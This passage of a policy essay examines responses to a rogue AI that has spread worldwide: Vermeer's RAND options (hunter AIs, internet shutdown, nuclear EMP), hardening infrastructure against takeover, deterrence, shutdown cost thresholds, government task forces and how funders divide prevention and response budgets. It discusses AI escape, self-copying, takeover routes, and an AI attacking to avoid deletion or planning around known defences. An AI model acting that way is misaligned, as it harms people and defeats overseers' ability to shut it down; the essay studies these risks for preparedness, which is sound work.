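*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. Michael Vermeer is a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the government. He considers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

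One option is to release another AI. This could be "digital vermin" that spread through computers and use up the processing power the escaped AI needs, or a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes the escaped AI's copies. The hunter would have an advantage because its makers could give it entire data centres, while its target would have to scavenge for computing power. But the hunter might need as much independence as its target to win, and people could then lose control of it too. An emergency off switch could also backfire if the escaped AI found it.

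Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, because they cannot quickly cut an AI off from power or networks. Neither kind exists yet.

Vermeer's next option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to stop the largest networks from exchanging traffic, switch off the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect cables and exchange points. The directory looks like the easiest target, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

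Physically disconnecting networks would be more thorough, but there are over a thousand internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Vermeer thinks disconnecting all of them in time is impossible. Cutting the busiest connections could still slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate.

An internet shutdown would disrupt payments, public safety and the control systems of essential industries. It would not remove the AI, and the people hunting for copies would also have to work without the internet. This is a reason to build separate emergency communications now, whether or not a shutdown is a good idea.

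The most extreme option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear weapons in space, and the pulse would damage electronics and power grids below. Each strong pulse would cover roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. Ordinary buildings provide some shielding, and data centres may provide more.

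The pulse could therefore leave an AI running in shielded facilities while people lost their electricity. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable even against an AI that threatens human survival.

He concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable. He considers AI tools somewhat more promising than the others, though highly speculative. Combining several measures would constrain the AI more, but might still not be enough. He writes that if no effective response exists, it is imperative never to face such a crisis.

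Vermeer assumes that the AI has already spread worldwide, which limits how far his study supports relying on prevention alone. A viral outbreak that defenders failed to stop early would look much the same, so his findings are as discouraging about last-resort defences in the viral model as in the decisive one. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he says are probably critical to an overall strategy. He expects planning with other countries to make more of these measures available. His study is therefore strong evidence against relying on one country to act alone at the last moment, but much weaker evidence against preparing a response in advance.

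### Could hardening make an impossible case recoverable?

The strongest challenge to the prevention-only thesis comes partly from Vermeer himself. In a separate RAND paper, he and Heitzenrater argue that security engineers can protect infrastructure even against a superintelligence by relying on limits that no intelligence can overcome. Gruetzemacher, who builds on that paper, sums up the approach by saying that people don't have to outsmart the AI. They need systems whose security depends on physics and mathematics. (He was also a peer reviewer of Vermeer's study of last-resort options, so the two are not independent voices.)

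For example, a manufacturer could build robots that stop working unless a system under human control regularly renews their permission. The check would be in the hardware, where new software cannot remove it. Governments could apply the same rule to armed drones. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no network connection can override, and could require two people to be present for a restart. Gruetzemacher also suggests monitoring the equipment needed to engineer pathogens, since so many takeover scenarios depend on a new virus.

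These measures would leave an AI with methods that can fail, such as persuading people. If it needs to persuade five officials and has an independent 80% chance with each, it will persuade all five only about a third of the time, and any official who refuses may report the attempt. A plan that depended only on hacking might avoid that risk.

Hardening of this kind assumes that a dangerous AI is already running, so it is not prevention. In the formula p = c × g × e, it lowers g, which is fixed at nearly 1 in the decisive model. If hardening works even some of the time, the claim that only prevention matters is false. The decisive model would still be right about timing, since nobody can install physical controls in power stations after an AI has taken them over.

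The Effective Altruism Forum essay *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences that could stop a superintelligence would also protect people from a company or government that used an obedient one to seize power. They would reduce the danger from open-weight models too. Solving alignment alone would do neither, because the owner of an aligned AI may still be ruthless.

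People who hold the decisive model reply that a far more capable AI would find a route nobody had closed. This objection applies to Gruetzemacher's method, which asks experts to list every condition that must hold for people to regain control, and then to protect each one. Nobody can know that the list is complete when the AI may be more inventive than the people who wrote it. Gruetzemacher admits that his examples have limitations and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

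Physical limits also protect a system only if people build it correctly. A cryptographic lock may be mathematically sound but run on a flawed chip. Many of the measures would have little effect unless they were used worldwide, because the AI could build its robots in a country that refused to install them. This makes the measures harder to achieve than Gruetzemacher suggests by calling resilience "politically tractable".

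An AI might already have been given the access it needs, so that it doesn't have to break in. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, expects AI systems to take on high-stakes work, possibly including defence and sensitive government tasks, with wide powers to carry it out. Hardware that checks for authorisation won't stop a system that the government has authorised. To guard against this, governments would have to keep AI out of the controls they rely on in an emergency, even where it would do the job better and more cheaply.

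The reply is weaker for the first AI that could win than for one vastly more capable than any defender, because the first is by definition only just able to win. Closing its easiest routes to victory would prevent it from winning until it became stronger or a stronger model replaced it.

### Would stronger defences deter it?

Gruetzemacher expects hardening to deter an AI as well as obstruct it. Suppose an AI values winning at 1, deletion at 0 and continuing to work for people at 0.6. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. Defences that cut this chance from 90% to 50% would then deter it from attacking.

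Gruetzemacher accepts that deterrence may fail against an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon. Developers might reduce its incentive to attack by promising to store retired models instead of deleting them, but that would help only if the AI valued being stored and believed the promise.

The AI must also know about the defences to be deterred by them, but it can use whatever it knows to plan around them. Governments face a similar problem with human enemies and usually reveal that they have a defence while hiding the details. Hiding the details is harder with an AI that may already be working on the government's own computers.

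Leaders may not carry out a threat to shut down power or networks. An AI that understood how many people would die in a long blackout might reasonably conclude that no president would order one.

### What a shutdown costs, and what a false alarm costs

Preparing society for a shutdown makes the threat of one more believable and the order easier to give. If hospitals have backup power and people have enough food, fewer people will die in a shutdown, so leaders can order one on weaker evidence.

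Suppose a shutdown would kill 10 million people in an unprepared society. If the alarm is real, the shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 100 million. Ordering it saves lives on average only if the alarm is more than 20% likely to be real, because 10 million is a fifth of the 50 million deaths it would be expected to prevent in a real emergency. If preparation cuts the deaths from a shutdown to 1 million, the threshold drops to 2%.

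Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no government has acted on their findings. Medicine and electricity would need similar plans, and a cold country would also have to heat homes in winter. Much of this preparation would also be useful after a cyberattack or a solar storm, so the money would not be wasted even if no AI ever escaped.

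Lowering the threshold also means acting on more false alarms. At 2%, a government that followed the calculation would order 50 shutdowns for every real emergency, and 49 of them would each kill a million people over a false alarm. No government would stay in power after the first few. Preparation makes each mistake less deadly, but it does not reduce the need to know whether an alarm is real.

The stakes in the decisive model make this worse. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people and a shutdown again has a 50% chance of preventing it, then even the unprepared society should order a shutdown when the chance of disaster is one in 400. Anyone who takes those numbers literally can justify killing 10 million people on very weak evidence. Gruetzemacher instead wants "extremely high-confidence" verification and approval at the highest political level before a Class 2 shutdown. That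 would prevent most false alarms, but it could delay the order until an AI had already won.

For this reason, he considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2. A breaker with only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day would still trip about once every three years. That may be tolerable for a single data centre, whose customers can move their work elsewhere, but not for a national grid. He estimates that Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

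He does allow for automatic shutdowns in extreme cases, such as when an AI has made it impossible for people to respond. He also suggests that operators might need instructions to shut down by default if they cannot reach anyone in charge. An ordinary communications failure could then cause a blackout. He also wants breakers to disconnect whatever they protect if someone tampers with them, so an attacker who could reach enough of them could cause a widespread shutdown. Hostile governments would have reason to do this, as would an AI that no longer depended on the public grid.

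### Who is preparing

Researchers have done most of the planning so far. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND, presents a framework that stresses organisational readiness and coordination between the many groups involved. In another RAND study, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and focus on the institutions it would need. Gruetzemacher considers Apollo's playbook more specific than either.

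RAND has also tested how officials might react to rogue AI agents, through exercises in which players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2025 that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident within one to three years. In 2026, the centre's researchers examined gaps in how the UK government would handle loss of control. They also proposed judging the danger by whether an AI's goals are misaligned, whether it accepts correction, and how much power it has. Alignment research deals with the first two. Hardening and tighter permissions limit an AI's power, so they can help even when its goals are wrong.

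The British government assesses all 23 of its national emergency response capabilities, and in 2026 it had outsiders or internal critics challenge the results for the first time. But it classes AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a sudden emergency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) concludes that the assessment is therefore Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. It also finds that loss-of-control scenarios could simultaneously strain up to 12 of the 13 capabilities it studies. A government that planned to move staff or equipment between emergency services could then find none to spare.

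China has a general emergency law that covers preparation, early warning, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the country's AI safety framework made preventing loss of control a principle in 2025. The law and the framework give officials a structure for an AI emergency plan, but the principle does not specify practical steps, such as which data centre to switch off.

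US President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton is prioritizing how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond. The force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations.

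The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force as focused on misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies. The task force could help against a criminal who releases self-copying agents, but prosecutors can do little about an AI acting on its own behalf.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI executives are also preparing for a catastrophe, specifically for the political reaction to it. Their plans are not mainly for hunting down an escaped AI. The version republished by Ya Libnan, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), adds that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson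 said the company's teams work through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is the American proposal closest to an emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers of the largest commercial systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November.

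The act would not have covered the incident at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing a model it had not released. The act applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, and by then many copies of a spreading AI might be on machines that the developer's switch did not control.

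## How a budget shifts with the odds given to each model

Suppose a government or donor can afford one more AI safety measure, and must choose between preventing a dangerous AI and paying a team to remove copies of one that has escaped. The better choice depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is and how much harm each would do.

### The basic sum

The numbers in this example are invented. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of restraint in AI development, similarly warns that its baseline numbers "are not estimates of national capabilities or catastrophe risk".

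Let s be the viral share of the total probability of catastrophe, so the decisive share is 1 − s. The preventive measure cuts both kinds of risk by 10%. The response measure costs the same and cuts viral risk by 30%, but does not reduce decisive risk.

If both disasters are equally bad, prevention removes a tenth of the total whatever the split:

0.1s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1

Prevention removes 0.1 of the total risk, and response removes 0.3s of it, where s is the share of the risk that is viral. Response is therefore the better use of the budget when s is above one third. For example, if the total chance of catastrophe is 10% and half of it is viral, prevention lowers the total to 9% and response lowers it to 8.5%.

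But people might recover from a viral disaster. Suppose it would do only a tenth as much harm as a decisive one. Counting harm in units of one decisive disaster, the two measures now remove:

- Prevention: 0.1 × 0.1s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 − 0.09s
- Response: 0.3 × 0.1s = 0.03s

Response removes more expected harm than prevention when 0.03s > 0.1 − 0.09s, or 0.12s > 0.1, which means s is above about 83%. With an even split, prevention now removes nearly four times as much expected harm as response. Somebody who thinks a viral catastrophe is more likely can therefore still have good reason to fund prevention first.

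For other inputs, let p be the cut from prevention, r the larger cut in viral risk from response, and d the harm of a viral disaster as a fraction of a decisive one. Response wins when

s > p / (p + d(r − p))

The table changes only r, the effectiveness of the response measure.

| Cut in viral risk from response | Viral share needed if both disasters are equally bad | Viral share needed if a viral disaster is a tenth as bad |
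|---|---|---|
| 15% | 67% | 95% |
| 20% | 50% | 91% |
| 30% | 33% | 83% |
| 50% | 20% | 71% |
| 100% | 10% | 53% |

In the last row, eliminating viral catastrophes does less good than cutting every risk by 10%, unless viral risk makes up more than half of the total. How bad a viral disaster would be can therefore matter more than how well the response works. Nobody knows which row is realistic, because the self-copying experiments included no defenders.

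The 10% for prevention is just as uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. It falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. This cut of almost half would beat the 30% response measure at any value of s. But restraining a whole industry costs far more than one takedown team, so the comparison would no longer be between measures of equal cost.

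### Where the odds might come from

An estimate of s could start with what a decisive catastrophe requires. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes a fast catastrophe (minutes to a couple of weeks) as a chain of six conditions, and argues that disagreements about fast takeoff are about which condition is implausible.

The paper identifies ways the chain could hold. A system capable of causing catastrophe may already exist, protected only by a narrow permission check. Or the AI may need only software, so it can learn what it needs and take control quickly. But if the plan depends on a new physical invention, slow testing breaks the chain even for a very intelligent AI.

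If each of the six conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all six would hold about 26% of the time. A donor who took 26% as the decisive share would probably underestimate it, because the remaining 74% includes both worlds with no catastrophe and slow decisive catastrophes, such as an AI that spends months gaining control inside the company that made it.

The chain is still useful for choosing what to fund. Someone who worries mainly about existing dangerous systems should fund hardening, meaning better security for those systems, even though the catastrophe they have in mind is decisive.

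### What the sum leaves out

A viral outbreak may be the first stage of a decisive catastrophe. Suppose one uncontained outbreak in five produces a successor that takes control, and the other four are each a tenth as bad as a decisive disaster. The average harm of an uncontained outbreak is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 of a decisive disaster, and the viral share above which response is the better use of the budget falls from 83% to 64%. This assumes that responders are equally good at stopping every outbreak. They may be worse at stopping those most likely to lead to a takeover, because a more capable AI is both harder to remove and more likely to produce a dangerous successor.

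An outbreak that people can see may also win support for prevention. One respondent to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which questioned 59 people before a summit on existential risk in February 2026, wanted to lay the groundwork for a strong reaction to a "shot across the bow". A warning can affect spending on both prevention and hardening, as the Hugging Face incident did later that year. OpenAI paused some training, which is prevention. It also committed $1 billion to defending essential American services against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This commitment, which includes AI tools and training, is mostly hardening.

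Warnings can change both the odds people give each model and what they fund. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on a survey of national security leaders that closed before the year's loss-of-control incidents. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure the incidents would have influenced the answers. This modestly favours funding response, since a team that contains a public outbreak limits the damage without hiding the warning.

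Funding response might also give false comfort. Officials who have a takedown team might allow riskier projects than they otherwise would. If this raises decisive risk by 5%, and a viral disaster is a tenth as bad as a decisive one, the net benefit of the response measure is 0.03s − 0.05(1 − s). The measure then does more harm than good unless s is above 62.5%, and it beats prevention only above 88%. The 5% is also an invented figure, and prevention can cause false comfort too. A government might neglect its defences because it trusts a treaty that another member is secretly breaking.

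Some measures reduce risk under both models. Suppose better monitoring of data centres costs the same as the other two measures and cuts viral risk by 20% and decisive risk by 8%. If the disasters are equally bad, monitoring is the best of the three when s is between 17% and 44%. If a viral disaster is a tenth as bad as a decisive one, monitoring is the best when s is between 67% and 89%. It is also a safer choice for someone who has little idea what s is, because it always reduces both risks and is never the worst of the three by a wide margin.

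The sum also covers a single purchase rather than a whole budget. *Defense in depth*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the three layers described by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, explains that when the total risk is the product of the risks at each layer, halving any one of them halves the total. A donor therefore gets the most from the layer where the next million buys the largest proportional cut in risk. Early money usually buys the easiest improvements, so a layer that nobody else funds can be good value even if it seems less important. As its funding grows, another layer becomes the better choice. This favours splitting a budget across layers, although in the plain decisive model no amount of money improves the response layer.

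### Three funders and their reasons

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, has by far the most money of the three. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the foundation's 26% stake in the company at around $130 billion. The foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes in 2026.

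One of those programmes is AI resilience, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that by mid-2026 the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The money covers biological defence, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, but he does not say how much goes to each.

He uses "resilience" more broadly than usual, to include research on keeping AI models under control, which is prevention. Much of the rest would help under either model of catastrophe. For example, he wants defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These would help against a virus released by a terrorist or by an AI like Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

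Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity. Fire burned cities down, and over time people developed hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Early electrical systems killed workers and bystanders before engineers agreed on safety standards. The comparison works only if disasters leave people alive and able to learn from them. That fits the viral model much better than the decisive one, though Zaremba admits that AI leaves far less time for learning. To justify funding model safety, he warns that models could "break out", deceive people and pursue their own goals, but this could happen in either kind of catastrophe.

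The programme's emphasis may change. The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September that Paul Christiano, who reportedly now wants a pause in AI development, had joined its board. There is no public sign yet of how this will affect the grants.

Britain's Alignment Project spends almost all its money on prevention. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The money comes from governments, companies and charities, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million of the total.

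The official reasons include little about what a catastrophe would look like. In Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warns that misaligned systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control". His warning could describe a worldwide outbreak or a sudden takeover. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also gives the economic reason that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, which a minister could accept without expecting any catastrophe.

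OpenAI's reasons for contributing are more informative. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's view that "AI resilience" and "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in stages and learning from what goes wrong, are essential. Like Zaremba's comparison with fire, iterative deployment depends on the assumption that early mistakes will be survivable. But OpenAI also wants to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more advanced AI, which is a reasonable precaution for someone who doubts that assumption.

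The institute has also funded resilience research, on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most, for work on protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society relies on. The alignment fund is nearly seven times as large, but outside donors helped pay for it, so the ratio doesn't show how the institute rates the two risks. In February 2026 the government expected a second alignment round that summer, but the institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

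MIRI, which drafted the treaty to halt superintelligence, is the smallest of the three. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and projected a budget of $8 million for 2026, with about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research, including most of its work on governance, and $2.6 million for running the organisation. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million in its December appeal and then received $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

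The reason MIRI gave donors is that the default outcome of building superintelligence is "lethal", and that people can still prevent its creation. The decisive model centres on the same belief that nobody will recover. MIRI does not say in the appeal whether the catastrophe would take an afternoon or several years.

| Funder | Amount | Main use | Belief about the disaster in its stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
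| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million in first grants | Resilience and prevention | Implies that people can learn from early failures |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in its first round | Prevention | None clear |
| MIRI | $8 million projected for 2026 | Prevention, through a halt | States that the outcome would be lethal |

The response measure in the worked example is a team that hunts down copies of an escaped AI, and none of the three describes a grant for such a team. Zaremba's cybersecurity work is the closest, because he expects AI to help defenders repair flaws and respond faster.

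One cannot reliably infer a value of s from these budgets. A donor who pays only for prevention may think viral risk is small, or large but recoverable. The donor may also expect governments to pay for response, or may know more alignment researchers than incident responders. The Foundation's first grants are about 16 times MIRI's annual budget mainly because the Foundation owns a quarter of OpenAI.

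### What surveys have asked experts

We found no survey that asks experts both how sudden or recoverable an AI catastrophe would be and what they would fund as a result. Several come close to asking one of the two.

In the largest study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% if organisations and governments took no additional measures, and still above 10% with practical safeguards.

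These figures can't supply a value for s, because the category combines self-proliferation with deception, weapons development and other abilities. They can't supply d either, because a costly outbreak and human extinction would both count as catastrophic on a scale whose highest level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts also judged who was most vulnerable and who was responsible for acting, but those ratings don't show which measures they would pay for.

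Two other studies deal more directly with the form a catastrophe might take. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers in 2021 about five kinds of catastrophe, including war and deliberate misuse, and found considerable disagreement about which was most likely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measured how convincing different threat models were to AI experts. Those least familiar with AI safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. Either study could help a donor judge how much experts disagree about s, but not how those experts would divide a budget.

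*Why They Disagree* (2025) examined public debates. The speakers disagreed about, among other things, how quickly a decisive ability could emerge. Some optimists argued that without a fast takeoff, society would have time to notice early signs and respond. This argument connects the form of the disaster to the value of response, but the speakers did not attach any sums of money to it.

The February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders covers resources in the most detail. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), they rated the need for further resources at −0.14 for preventing takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Only 15% chose technical safety research when asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy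 and policy were among the most popular choices, and one respondent wanted "much more" for a slowdown or pause.

The organisers found that people who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to linking beliefs about the danger with priorities, but expecting AI early is different from expecting a sudden catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that human-level AI could arrive soon and still improve gradually afterwards. Someone could expect it in 2030 and fear a slow outbreak, while someone else expects it in 2045 and fears a takeover within a week.

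The sample is also narrow. A commenter complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared their outlook and had given them memos promoting some of the same priorities. The organisers agreed that this had some effect but thought it was smaller than he suggested. He also noted that the question about resources was ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted more for everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where any increase requires a cut elsewhere.

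Attendees broadly agreed that AI safety has a greater shortage of skilled people than of money. If they are right, funding one measure may not require giving up another with the same price. An alignment researcher can't easily become a botnet investigator, so a donor might fund both kinds of work and be limited by the number of people available to hire for each.
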